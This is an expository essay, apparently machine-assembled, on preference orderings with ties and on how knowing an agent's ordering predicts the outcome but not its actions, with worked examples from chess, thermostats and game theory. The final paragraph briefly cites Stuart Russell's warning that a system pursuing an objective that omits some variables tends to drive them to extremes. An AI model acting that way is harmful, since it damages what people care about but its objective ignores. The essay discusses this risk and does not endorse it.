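# Preference orderings with indifference classes as a model of what an agent steers toward

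## What is a preference ordering with indifference classes?

A preference ordering is a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better in which several outcomes may share a rank. The outcomes at one rank form an indifference class. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, uses such rankings to describe what a person or other agent wants. Agent foundations, a younger field that looks for mathematical descriptions of goal-directed systems, uses them to describe what an agent steers toward. An agent steers when, across varying circumstances, it acts so that the outcome ranks higher in its ordering than it otherwise would.

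A chess player ranks winning above drawing and drawing above losing. An enormous number of final positions count as wins, and if she cares only about the result, she ranks them all equally. An observer who knows her ranking and believes she plays well can expect the game to end in one of those positions, but can't predict which one. The ordering doesn't record where her preferences came from or how strongly she feels them.

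### Outcomes and comparisons

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, at whatever level of detail the model uses. The outcomes in a model must be mutually exclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out that someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat has not compared two outcomes, because she might have both. The outcomes could instead be a dog alone, a cat alone, both, and neither. Outcomes are also results, not the goods that lead to them. Whether someone would rather have wood or bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter.

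Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, treat an individual's preferences as her answers to an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of outcomes X and Y, she must answer that she prefers X, prefers Y, or finds them equally desirable. She cannot answer that one is "much better" or "slightly better" than the other. She can also have preferences about outcomes she does not control, such as the weather.

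Three symbols record the replies. X > Y means the agent ranks X above Y (strict preference). X ~ Y means the agent ranks X and Y exactly equal (indifference). X ≥ Y means the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Economists usually start from ≥ and define the other two from it. X ~ Y holds when X ≥ Y and Y ≥ X both hold, and X > Y holds when X ≥ Y holds but Y ≥ X does not.

A set of replies counts as a ranking only if it meets two conditions.

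- **Completeness:** for any outcomes X and Y, either X ≥ Y or Y ≥ X, or both. The agent leaves no question blank.
- **Transitivity:** if X ≥ Y and Y ≥ Z, then X ≥ Z.

A relation that meets both conditions is called a weak order, a total preorder or, in much of economics, a preference relation. The word "weak" means that the order allows ties.

Completeness rules out a fourth reply, "I cannot compare them". That reply would leave what some decision theorists call a preferential gap, which is different from a tie. A person can also rank two things equally and still tell them apart, as the blogger Psy-Kosh (2009) notes in passing in *How Not to be Stupid*. For example, a diner may be able to taste which of two wines is in her glass but not mind which one the waiter brings.

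Now take five outcomes and the ordering

A < B ~ C < D ~ E.

The agent likes B more than A, likes B and C equally, likes D more than C, and likes D and E equally. These comparisons cover four of the ten pairs that five outcomes make. The other six follow by transitivity: A ranks below C, D and E; B ranks below D and E; and C ranks below E.

### Why the ties form classes

The single line above groups the outcomes into blocks. A weak order always allows this grouping because indifference is an equivalence relation, meaning it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Each property takes one step to prove.

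- **Reflexive:** completeness applies to an outcome paired with itself, so X ≥ X, and therefore X ~ X.
- **Symmetric:** X ~ Y stands for the two statements X ≥ Y and Y ≥ X. Y ~ X stands for the same two.
- **Transitive:** suppose X ~ Y and Y ~ Z. From X ≥ Y and Y ≥ Z it follows that X ≥ Z. From Z ≥ Y and Y ≥ X it follows that Z ≥ X. Hence X ~ Z.

An indifference class consists of an outcome and everything that ties with it. Every outcome belongs to a class because it ties with itself. No outcome belongs to two different classes. If an outcome Z were in both, every member of one would tie with Z, and therefore with every member of the other, so the two classes would be the same.

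A weak order on outcomes amounts to a strict ranking of the indifference classes. Suppose X > Y, and let X′ be any outcome that ties with X and Y′ any outcome that ties with Y. Then X′ ≥ X ≥ Y ≥ Y′, so X′ ≥ Y′. If Y′ ≥ X′ also held, then Y ≥ Y′ ≥ X′ ≥ X would give Y ≥ X, which contradicts X > Y. So X′ > Y′. Comparing one member from each class therefore settles how the whole classes compare, and two different classes never tie.

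The upper set of an outcome X is the set of all outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as X. It includes X and everything tied with X. For the five outcomes above:

| Indifference class | Rank | Upper set of each member |
|---|---|---|
| {D, E} | highest | {D, E} |
| {B, C} | middle | {B, C, D, E} |
| {A} | lowest | {A, B, C, D, E} |

The upper sets nest inside one another, and tied outcomes have the same upper set. We can recover the classes from the upper sets by subtraction. For example, removing {D, E} from {B, C, D, E} leaves {B, C}. The classes are arranged like an archery target, with the best class as the bullseye and successively worse classes as the rings around it. Shots in the same ring score the same. The upper set of an outcome is the disc out to and including its ring, which contains every shot that scores at least as well.

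### How much the ties add

Allowing ties substantially increases the number of possible rankings. Three outcomes have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict rankings, but 13 rankings if ties are allowed. These are the 6 strict rankings, 6 with one tied pair, and 1 in which all three outcomes tie. There are 6 with a tied pair because there are three ways to choose the pair, and the third outcome can rank above or below it. Allowing ties raises the number of rankings from 120 to 541 for five outcomes, and from 3,628,800 to 102,247,563 for ten. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the counts with ties under the name *Fubini numbers*.

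Of the 541 orderings of five outcomes, one has a single class, 30 have two, 150 have three, 240 have four, and 120 have five. Those with five classes are the strict rankings. The example A < B ~ C < D ~ E has three classes. An observer who assumed from the start that the agent never ties two outcomes would have ruled out 421 of the 541 candidates, including the correct one.

Transitivity instead narrows the possibilities, and by much more. An agent could fill in the questionnaire for five outcomes in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, since it has ten questions with three permitted replies each. Only 541 of these, fewer than one in a hundred, are weak orders.

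Real people's answers rarely form an exact weak order. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire of this kind online, asking for all 36 comparisons between nine holiday packages. By April 2018 it had received about 1,300 responses, and only 15% of them were free of any violation of transitivity. The median respondent gave inconsistent answers on 6 of the 84 possible triples of packages, and the average was 9.5. Someone answering at random would violate transitivity on about 44 triples, because 14 of the 27 ways to answer the three questions about a triple violate it. People are far more consistent than that, but the model is still only an approximation for them, at least when they are working through a long and tiring form.

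### The level of detail decides what counts as a tie

Whoever builds the model chooses how finely to describe the outcomes, and this choice determines where the ties are. For the chess player who cares only about the result, a model that describes each game by its result alone has three outcomes (win, draw, loss) and no ties. A model that describes each game by its full list of moves has vastly more outcomes, but they still fall into three indifference classes. Two wins with different moves are tied outcomes in this finer model, whereas the coarse model treats them as the same outcome. Her preferences are the same in both models, and either model will do.

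A second player also cares about style and would rather win with a brilliant attack than by waiting for her opponent to blunder. The coarse description no longer works for her, because "win" covers outcomes that she does not rank equally. If she always puts the result first and uses style only to rank games with the same result, her ordering is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

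Merging outcomes does no harm as long as they all come from the same indifference class. In the running example, B and C can become one outcome, and so can D and E, which leaves a strict ranking of three outcomes. C and D cannot be merged, because an outcome described only as "C or D" has no single place in the ordering. It ties with B if it turns out to be C and beats B if it turns out to be D.

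A sensible agent can look inconsistent if the outcomes are described too coarsely. In the discussion under Psy-Kosh's post, one reader objected that he might prefer an Italian restaurant to a Mexican one but still go to the Mexican one because his friends wanted to. Another reader replied that the objection left the friends out of the outcomes. With them included, he prefers Italian with friends to Mexican with friends, and Mexican with friends to Italian alone. Only the last two are available, so going to the Mexican restaurant is consistent with his preferences.

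This repair is easy to abuse. If dinner on Tuesday and the same dinner on Wednesday always count as different outcomes, then no comparison comes up twice, and no series of choices could show that an agent lacks a consistent ordering. The way outcomes are described therefore needs a justification other than making the agent's choices look consistent.

People's preferences can also depend on how an outcome is described. Two entries in Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire described the same weekend in Paris, but listed the hotel class, food rating and price in a different order. Almost all respondents said they were indifferent between the two, but a quarter of them gave answers that broke transitivity when they compared each version with a third, slightly different weekend. An ordering ranks outcomes, so the model treats the two entries as one and cannot represent the effect of the wording.

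### Numbers and chances

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes and equal numbers for ties. For example, it might assign 1 to A, 2 to B and C, and 3 to D and E. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as an even chance of A or D. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. With the utilities above, an even chance of A or D has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

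The ordering by itself contains none of these numbers, and it takes theorems to establish when an ordering can be turned into them.

### From shoppers to minds

Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and they took utility to be the quantity of pleasure that a thing yields. To prefer X to Y was just to get more pleasure from X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in the first decade of the twentieth century that nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to ordinal comparisons, which give only rank. Preference thus became the basic notion instead of being explained by utility.

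How far Pareto himself followed this through is disputed. *A Note on Pareto's "Sunto"* (2005) recounts that later economists, relying only on his mature French-language works, debated whether he was an inconsistent believer in ordinal utility, a believer in cardinal utility (which also measures the gaps between ranks), or simply confused.

The British economists Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, were more thorough and wanted to remove cardinal utility from economics altogether. They insisted that this was more than a change of method, because it rested on a demonstration that a theorist can construct a scale of preferences from people's observable behavior but cannot derive one particular utility function from that scale. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and the numbers 1, 50, 50, 51, 51 put the outcomes A to E in the same order. Cardinal utility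 later returned, notably with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, but they treated preference as basic and derived the numbers from it.

All of this concerned people, mostly consumers. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, used the same structure to describe the motivations of any mind. The ordering A < B ~ C < D ~ E is his illustration. He wanted to explain what an observer knows about a chess champion such as Garry Kasparov when the observer cannot guess the next move but still expects him to win. His answer was that the observer has a belief about the champion's ordering and a belief about the champion's ability to reach the upper end of it. Economists typically use an ordering to work out which item someone will pick from a set of options, whereas Yudkowsky used it to predict where the world will end up after a capable agent has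 acted on it.

Some later work in agent foundations also drops the requirement that a mind hold the preferences. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an undated web page, puts an order on the states of a physical system, which need not contain anyone for whom one state is better than another, as with a ball rolling down a hill. The page's definition requires one of any two different states to be greater, so there are no ties and every indifference class has a single member. This special case is too narrow for the page's own first example, which orders physical objects by height, because two objects can be equally tall.

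## How does knowing the ordering let an observer predict the result but not the actions?

Most forecasts work forward from present conditions. To predict where a rolling cart will stop, an engineer starts with its speed and the slope of the floor. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* deals with forecasts in which the observer correctly predicts the result of a process but cannot predict the steps that lead to it.

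### The champion and the driver

Suppose Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, whom Yudkowsky calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either man's move, he can only look for the best move he can find himself, so in any given position he makes the same guess for both. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player. This belief doesn't change his guesses about moves, so he concludes that it concerns the final position, which he expects to belong to the class of wins for Kasparov. A vast number of final positions lie outside that class, and any of them would count against this prediction. The higher he rates Kasparov above Mr. G, the more probability he puts on the class.

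An observer can make the same forecasts of two players' moves and still expect different results, so his forecast of the result is not built up from his forecasts of the moves. Yudkowsky made this point with an imaginary chess computer. For every position, he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and the computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. In any position, his forecast is the same for both opponents, yet he expects to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov, because only Kasparov chooses each move for its effect on the result. If the computer makes a move he thought very unlikely, he assumes it has blundered, but if Kasparov makes the same move, he assumes Kasparov has seen something.

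In the other example, Yudkowsky is visiting a city he doesn't know, and a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, but he is confident before he gets into the car that they will arrive at the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took a completely different route. He doesn't need to know where the trip starts.

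Some actions are easier to predict. If only one bridge leads to the airport, the observer can predict that the friend will cross it. The observer can also use the ordering to rule out some actions, such as boarding a ferry that would make the friend miss the flight. The ordering doesn't determine which of the remaining routes the friend will take, but someone who knew the city and the friend's habits might predict that too.

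### What the observer must get right

Yudkowsky has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, that the friend can plan well enough to drive to the airport, and that the friend knows the city. The forecast can fail if any of these beliefs is false.

If the friend secretly wants him to stay another day, the car will end up somewhere other than the airport. Skill then makes the forecast worse, because a skilled driver is more likely than a clumsy one to succeed in making him miss the flight. Incomplete knowledge of the ordering also limits prediction. An observer who knows how strong Kasparov is, but not which color he is playing, cannot predict whether White or Black will win, which, as Yudkowsky noted, is different from predicting a draw.

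Now suppose the friend wants to reach the airport but cannot plan a route. He turns more or less at random, so the observer can only expect him to end up somewhere in the city. Ability in this sense includes resources. One commenter on the essay asked whether intelligence in this sense was any different from wealth or power. Another replied that wealth lies outside the agent and so changes with the surroundings, whereas intelligence stays the same. That distinction matters for measuring intelligence but much less for predicting the result, since money for a taxi can get the friend to the airport as surely as a good sense of direction.

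How well the friend knows the situation depends on which city he is in. In a city he has never visited, the forecast is weaker, although his wishes and his planning are unchanged. A false belief can do more harm than ignorance, because if he thinks the flight leaves from the city's other airport, he will drive efficiently to the wrong one. The observer doesn't need to know the way herself, but she does need to be right that the friend knows it.

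### The prediction under full control

An agent has full control over a set of outcomes, called its reachable outcomes, when it can bring about any of them, knows how to do so, and meets no interference. If there are finitely many reachable outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee that at least one, X, satisfies X ≥ Y for every reachable Y. The observer predicts that the result will be in the highest reachable class, meaning it will be X or another reachable outcome that ties with X.

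Under the ordering A < B ~ C < D ~ E, an agent that can reach only A, B and C will end at B or C, and the observer can't tell from the ordering which is more likely. If the agent can also reach D, it will end there. The observer can predict a single outcome then only because E, which ties with D, is out of reach.

The prediction is more informative when the highest reachable class is small compared with everything that could have happened. If nearly all the reachable outcomes are in that class, almost any result will fit the prediction, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that the agent was steering.

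### The prediction under limited control

Most agents only influence the chances of the various outcomes. Yudkowsky claims informally that the more intelligent he believes such an agent to be, the more probability he puts on outcomes that rank high in its ordering. Stochastic dominance is one way to make this exact. One lottery over outcomes stochastically dominates another if, for every rank, it gives at least as high a chance of finishing at that rank or above, and for some rank a higher chance. On this reading, a more intelligent agent faces a lottery that dominates the one a less intelligent agent would face.

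Suppose a weaker agent reaches {A}, {B, C} and {D, E} with chances 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and a stronger agent reaches them with chances 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. Adding up the chances from the top gives:

| Result | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| In {D, E} | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| In {B, C} or above | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| In {A} or above | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The stronger agent's chance is higher in two rows and equal in the last, so its lottery dominates. The comparison has to use upper sets instead of single classes. The stronger agent is less likely to finish in {B, C} itself, 0.25 against 0.50, because it is more likely to finish in a higher-ranked class.

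The stronger agent can dominate the weaker one and still do worse on a single try. If each agent tries once, independently, the stronger one finishes in a higher class with probability 0.54, they finish in the same class with probability 0.345, and the weaker one finishes higher with probability 0.115. So an observer needs many trials to check a claim of dominance, unless the difference in ability is very large.

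Yudkowsky did not state his claim in terms of dominance, and a more capable agent, in the ordinary sense, doesn't always achieve dominance, partly because it may gamble. Suppose it finds a risky plan that gives chances of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70. Its chance of reaching {D, E} is 0.70, far above the weaker agent's 0.30, but its chance of reaching {B, C} or above is only 0.75, below the weaker agent's 0.80. Neither lottery dominates the other. A chess player who needs a win in the last round of a tournament may be in this position, because attacking recklessly makes her both win and lose more often than a cautious, weaker player would. The ordering alone doesn't determine whether the gamble is worth taking, and the same problem arises with chance events in general.

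Other people may also respond to the agent's ability. In a three-player board game, the two weaker players may join forces against the strongest, who then wins less often than she would if they underrated her. Her skill would produce dominance if the others didn't change their behavior in response. Ability can also depend on the circumstances. A taxi driver who outperforms every rival in London may do worse in Rome than a beginner there. "More able" therefore has a definite meaning only once the observer specifies the circumstances and the opponents.

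### Adding an opponent

Yudkowsky would expect an agent facing a powerful enemy to finish low in its own ordering, but to lose less badly the more intelligent it was. Game theory offers a way to work out what capable players will do when they take turns, everyone sees every move, and the game must end.

The method is backward induction, which means solving the game from its end. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) sets it out as an algorithm. The algorithm picks a position from which every move ends the game, finds the move that gives the player whose turn it is the best outcome, and treats the position as if it were that outcome. It repeats this until only the starting position is left. Each comparison of outcomes uses one player's point of view, so the algorithm needs only a ranking for each player.

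If two moves tie for best, the algorithm may choose either. Apt and Simon prove that the results it can produce this way are exactly the game's subgame perfect equilibria. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of complete plans, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own plan, starting from any position, even one that play never reaches.

In a small game with the running example's outcomes, the agent moves left or right. If it moves left, an opponent picks A or D. If it moves right, the opponent picks B or C. The opponent's ordering is the reverse of the agent's, so A is its favorite, B and C tie in the middle, and D and E tie at the bottom.

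If the agent moves left, the opponent will pick A. If the agent moves right, the opponent has no preference between its options, but both belong to the indifference class {B, C}. The agent prefers that class to A, so it moves right. In this case an observer can predict both the agent's action and that the game will end in {B, C}, but not how the opponent will break its tie between B and C. With full control the agent would have reached D, so opposition has lowered its result by one rank.

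### Zermelo's theorem

The best-known result of this kind is about chess and is now named after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. It shows that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw, but it doesn't show which of these is true.

Apt and Simon's proof starts with games that have no draws. They label every final position with the winner's color and then work backward. A position where it is White's turn gets the label White if some move leads to a position labeled White, and Black if every move leads to a position labeled Black. The same rule applies on Black's turns with the colors exchanged. The starting position eventually gets a label, and the player of that color can force a win.

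Chess has draws, so we apply the argument twice. If we count every draw as a win for Black, we find that either White can force a real win or Black can force at least a draw. If we count every draw as a win for White, we find that either Black can force a real win or White can force at least a draw. The two players cannot both force a win, so one of the three cases in the theorem must hold.

Each count divides White's ordering at one rank into an upper set and everything below it. The same step works for any number of classes if the two players' orderings are exact opposites. Let K be the highest class such that the agent can force a result in K or above. The agent cannot force a result above K, so by the two-result argument the opponent can force a result in K or below. If both do so, the game ends in K. In the left-or-right game, the agent can force {B, C, D, E} by moving right. It cannot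 force {D, E}, because the opponent can answer left with A, and moving right leads only to B or C. So K is {B, C}.

Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that most modern accounts misdescribe Zermelo's 1913 paper. He considered two players with strictly opposed interests, no chance moves and finitely many positions, but he allowed play to go on forever. He mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win, and he did not use backward induction. According to Schwalbe and Walker, László Kalmár clearly stated the win-lose-or-draw result in 1928–29, and the first proof by backward induction seems to be von Neumann and Morgenstern's in 1944.

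Under the theorem, an agent that can find and carry out the right strategy will finish in K or above against any opponent, and an opponent's mistakes can only raise the result. The theorem doesn't explain why Kasparov should beat Mr. G. If both sides can force a draw in chess, two perfect players would draw every game. Yudkowsky's forecast depends on Mr. G making mistakes more often than Kasparov does, so it is a claim about relative ability and falls under stochastic dominance.

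### When the players' ties differ

Now change one thing in the left-or-right game and make the opponent indifferent between A and D. It still has no preference between B and C. The agent's ordering stays the same, so A is its worst outcome and D is one of its best. The opponent now has four equally good plans:

| Opponent's answer to left | Opponent's answer to right | Agent's best move | Result |
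|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Right | B |
| A | C | Right | C |
| D | B | Left | D |
| D | C | Left | D |

Only the plans in the top two rows were possible before, and both led to {B, C}. Now the result can also be D, which belongs to a higher class. Backward induction also assumes that the agent correctly anticipates the opponent's answer. If the agent moves left hoping for D and gets A, it finishes in the lowest class. The observer can therefore no longer predict the class of the result, even though she knows both orderings completely and both players are perfectly competent. The agent can still guarantee {B, C} by moving right, but the orderings don't determine whether it will prefer that to risking a move left.

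The trouble arises when one player is indifferent between two outcomes and the other isn't. Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, introduced a condition that excludes such cases, called "transference of decision-maker indifference". As Koriyama and Núñez (2013) word it in *Hybrid Procedures*, if a player is indifferent between two strategy profiles that differ only in that player's own choice, all the other players must be indifferent too. A common way to simplify a game is to delete strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. What remains can depend on the order of deletion, and Marx and Swinkels wanted to know when it doesn't.

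Apt and Simon prove that in every finite turn-taking game that meets the condition, each player gets the same payoff in every subgame perfect equilibrium. The outcome therefore falls in one predictable indifference class for each player. They conjectured in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) that this also holds for infinite game trees in which every play ends.

Exactly opposed orderings always meet the condition. X ≥ Y for one player means Y ≥ X for the other, so both players tie exactly the same pairs of outcomes. The altered game violates the condition because, when the agent moves left, the opponent can switch between A and D, which it ranks equally, and make the result much better or worse for the agent.

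The condition can hold even when the players don't share every tie. Suppose the agent is still indifferent between B and C, but the opponent, who again prefers A to D, now also prefers B to C. The condition still holds because the agent can never switch between B and C by changing its own move. The observer can now predict B exactly. A prediction can also be possible when the condition fails. If the left branch offered A or B and the opponent were indifferent between them, the condition would fail, but the agent would still end in {B, C} however the opponent broke the tie.

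The effect of an unshared tie can be small. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a good in whole percentages, and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder offered 0% is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, but the proposer isn't. Apt and Simon show that backward induction gives two solutions. If the responder would accept 0%, the proposer takes 100%. If the responder would reject 0% but accept 1%, the proposer takes 99%. They add that people in experiments often play neither solution, so this model of what players want and how they reason fits many real players poorly.

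### When foresight makes both players worse off

In games where the orderings are not opposed, more ability on both sides can lead to a worse result for both. The economist Robert Rosenthal's centipede game is an example. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, for at most six turns in all. In the version that Apt and Simon use, stopping at turns one to six gives the players payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4), (5, 3) and (4, 6) respectively, and never stopping gives (6, 5).

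At the last turn, the second player prefers 6 to 5 and stops. The first player foresees this and would stop one turn earlier to get 5 instead of 4. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so the first player stops at once. Of the seven possible results, this is the second worst for the first player and the worst for the second. Two players who kept going without looking ahead would get the first player's best result and the second player's second best.

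An observer who trusts backward induction will predict an immediate stop, but the justification for that trust is contested. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that backward induction gives the right result if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His proof covers games in which no player with a move to make is indifferent between any two results that can follow. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected that Aumann's notion of rationality involves reasoning about positions that a player knows will never arise. Using a different notion, he built a model in which rationality is common knowledge and play still departs from backward induction. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern later traced the disagreement to these two notions of rationality. The dispute doesn't affect the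 floor in games with exactly opposed orderings, because a strategy that forces K works whatever the other player believes.

### Pinballs and thermostats

In the comments on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader called Nominull objected that nobody can calculate how a pinball will bounce off the bumpers either, even though everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Nominull questioned whether this makes gravity intelligent.

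Someone who had the correct probabilities for Kasparov's move in every possible position, and the same for his opponent, could in principle calculate his chance of winning. The observer needs to know that he is trying to win because she has only poor guesses about his moves. One commenter argued that probabilities for each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will end, whereas probabilities for each of Kasparov's choices are not enough to predict the result of the game, which overstates the difference.

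A better reply is that gravity won't take water a short way uphill so that it can run much farther downhill. A pinball can get stuck behind a fault in the machine, and if something blocks the hole, the ball stops somewhere else. When a road is closed, the friend drives away from the airport for a few blocks to get there in the end. Steering has to work across varying circumstances, so an observer can test for it by changing them. The ball passes part of this test because it reaches the hole from many starting points, but it fails when it would first have to move away from the hole. One commenter concluded that optimization is a matter of degree. The formal model fits that view better than it fits a sharp line, because the definition of an ordering lets an observer rank the ball's positions by height. Nominull's example does show that a predictable result is not enough to establish that something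 is steering.

Another commenter noted that some results are predictable because almost everything leads to them. If a class contains 99.9999% of all possible states, an observer who knows nothing about any agent can be 99.9999% sure that the result will fall in that class. Measures of steering in bits compare the result with this kind of baseline.

Richard Kennaway objected that there was nothing strange to explain. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. This is how control systems work, and Kasparov and the driver are further examples because they too choose each action to suit the circumstances. He added that an observer can recognize a control system inside a black box when the result stays constant while the actions vary.

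A reader replied that this was Yudkowsky's own point, and it largely was. But the thermostat shows that one of the premises was too narrow. Yudkowsky assumed his friend was a good planner, but a thermostat works without planning, by comparing a reading with a setting and turning the heating on or off. The forecast therefore requires only that the agent's actions suit the circumstances, whatever mechanism produces them.

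The rest of the model also applies to the thermostat. An observer can rank temperatures by how close they are to 20°C, which puts 19°C and 21°C in the same indifference class. The forecast can fail in the same ways. The observer may be wrong about the ordering because someone has changed the setting, the thermostat may be unable to warm the room because the heater is too weak for the weather, or it may have false information because a candle next to the sensor makes a cold room register as warm.

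The thermostat and the driver differ in the range of disturbances they can handle. If someone leaves a window open in January, the thermostat can only keep the heating on, while a person who wanted the room at 20°C would close the window. An observer who knew only that both rank 20°C highest would predict 20°C in both cases and be wrong about the thermostat. She also has to learn which disturbances an agent can handle, by finding out how it works or by watching how it responds to different ones.

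## What decides between outcomes that the agent ranks equally?

If a thermostat is set to 20°C and the heater is weak, the room will sit at 19°C in January, not at 21°C, although the ordering ranks the two temperatures equally. The weather determines which of them occurs, and the ordering contains no information about the weather. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky calls classes such as "Kasparov wins" extremely vague. This vagueness matters a great deal to anyone who cares which outcome in the class occurs, but not to someone who only wants to know who won.

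### Picking

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. As Cass Sunstein recounts in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they said that a person chooses only when she takes an alternative because she prefers it. A shopper who takes one of two identical cartons of milk is picking.

Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, following a brute desire and tossing a coin. An observer has reason to distinguish them too. If the shopper has a hunch that the left carton is fresher, or simply wants the left one, she prefers it and never ranked the two equally. If she tosses a fair coin, she is equally likely to take either carton. If she just picks, the observer can't assume even odds, because she may take the left carton nine times in ten out of habit. He can only find that out by watching her.

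Chance can also favor one tied outcome over another. Suppose an agent with the ordering A < B ~ C < D ~ E searches at random and stops as soon as it reaches {D, E}. If nine out of ten routes into that class lead to E, the agent will end at E nine times in ten. A program that goes through a list and replaces its current candidate only when it finds a strictly better one always returns the first of the items tied for best, so the order of the list decides. Another agent may decide instead, as the opponent did between B and C in the left-or-right game.

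Someone may choose differently on different days because she is indifferent between the options, because she is unable to decide between them, or because she occasionally passes over the best one to try something else (Ok and Tserenjigmid, *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, 2022). If she is indifferent, picking at random leaves her no worse off. *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that if she cannot compare the options, systematic randomizing can lose her money.

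### Costs

Suppose D takes the agent eleven minutes to bring about and E takes ten, and the agent would rather save the minute. It will bring about E every time. A complete outcome includes the time spent, so the agent ranks "E after ten minutes" above "D after eleven minutes", and the saved minute isn't breaking a tie between them. D and E tie only in a coarser description that leaves out the time. If the agent doesn't care about the extra minute, the complete outcomes tie too, and the minute gives it no reason to prefer E.

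Ties between coarsely described outcomes are still useful. The economists Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard excluded indifference from their theory of action. The philosopher Robert Nozick replied, in a passage quoted in *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference*, that they need it to explain what a commodity is and what a unit of one is. Eggs are a commodity because a buyer doesn't mind which egg she gets. She is indifferent when the eggs are described only as eggs, but she may prefer one over another if the description mentions that one is cracked or sits on a higher shelf.

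Ties also turn up in experiments. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) reports on 282 subjects who could choose several gift-card bundles from each menu. Models that permit ties fitted most subjects well, and the rankings recovered from their choices typically contained ties. Adding a cent to one of two exactly tied bundles would still break the tie, provided the subject cared about the cent.

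### When someone else cares about the difference

Suppose the agent has the usual ordering, A < B ~ C < D ~ E, and a second party has the ordering E < A < B < C < D. The agent ranks D and E equally, but D is the second party's best outcome and E is its worst.

An agent with full control will always reach an outcome in {D, E}. If it breaks the tie with a fair coin, the second party gets D, its best outcome, half the time and E, its worst, the other half. If one of the two takes the agent slightly less time or effort to reach, the agent will always choose that one, and the second party will get the same outcome every time. The agent bears the second party no ill will in any of these cases. The size of the difference doesn't matter, because saving a second determines the result as completely as saving an hour if the agent cares about both.

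The agent's ability does matter. The weaker and stronger agents compared earlier reached {D, E} with probabilities 0.30 and 0.70. If each can select freely between D and E once it gets that far, the second party's chance of getting E is:

| What settles D or E | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is slightly cheaper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fair coin | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
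| E is slightly cheaper | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

An observer who knows the agent's ordering and its ability knows which column applies, but not which row.

The second party can sometimes exploit the agent's near-indifference. If E saves the agent a minute, any offer worth slightly more than a minute of its time will make it bring about D instead. To do this, the second party has to find out about the tie in time and have something the agent wants.

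### Moving disorder into what the agent ignores

Yudkowsky argued in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that optimization depends on there being things the agent doesn't care about. In his example, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows whether it is set to 1 or 0. The agent cares very much about the switch and can force it to 1. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the agent must then dump one bit of entropy somewhere else, for instance by radiating into space a photon of waste heat that it doesn't care about at all.

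We can follow the disorder by counting states. Suppose the photon has two possible states, p and q, and starts in p. Before the operation, the world is in state 0p or 1p, and the agent doesn't know which indifference class that state belongs to. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into one, so two possibilities must remain afterward, 1p and 1q. The agent ranks these equally, so it now knows the world's indifference class but not which of the two states the world is in.

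Yudkowsky also claimed that if our preferences did not divide the world into variables we care about and everything else, the second law would prevent us from ever optimizing. This is true of some agents in the example. Suppose the agent cares about the photon as much as the switch, so that its ordering is 0q < 0p ~ 1q < 1p. The world is then in the top or middle class both before and after the operation. No other operation would do better, because the top class has only one member and the two possible starting states can't both end up there.

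The claim is too strong as a general rule. An agent with the ordering 0q < 0p < 1q < 1p cares about both variables and has no ties, but it still benefits from the operation, which replaces its third-best state with its second-best. Even the agent that cares equally about both variables can turn the bad state 0q into 1p if it knows that it is starting from 0q. The second law limits how far an agent can reduce the number of possibilities, but it doesn't stop the agent from exchanging them for better ones. Yudkowsky also made the milder observation that people care more about the variables they plan to alter than about their waste heat, and the argument supports that much better.

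### Objectives that leave something out

Nobody minds what happens to the photon, but an agent may also ignore things that matter to other people. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the rest to extreme values, so the things an agent ignores don't always end up in a random state.

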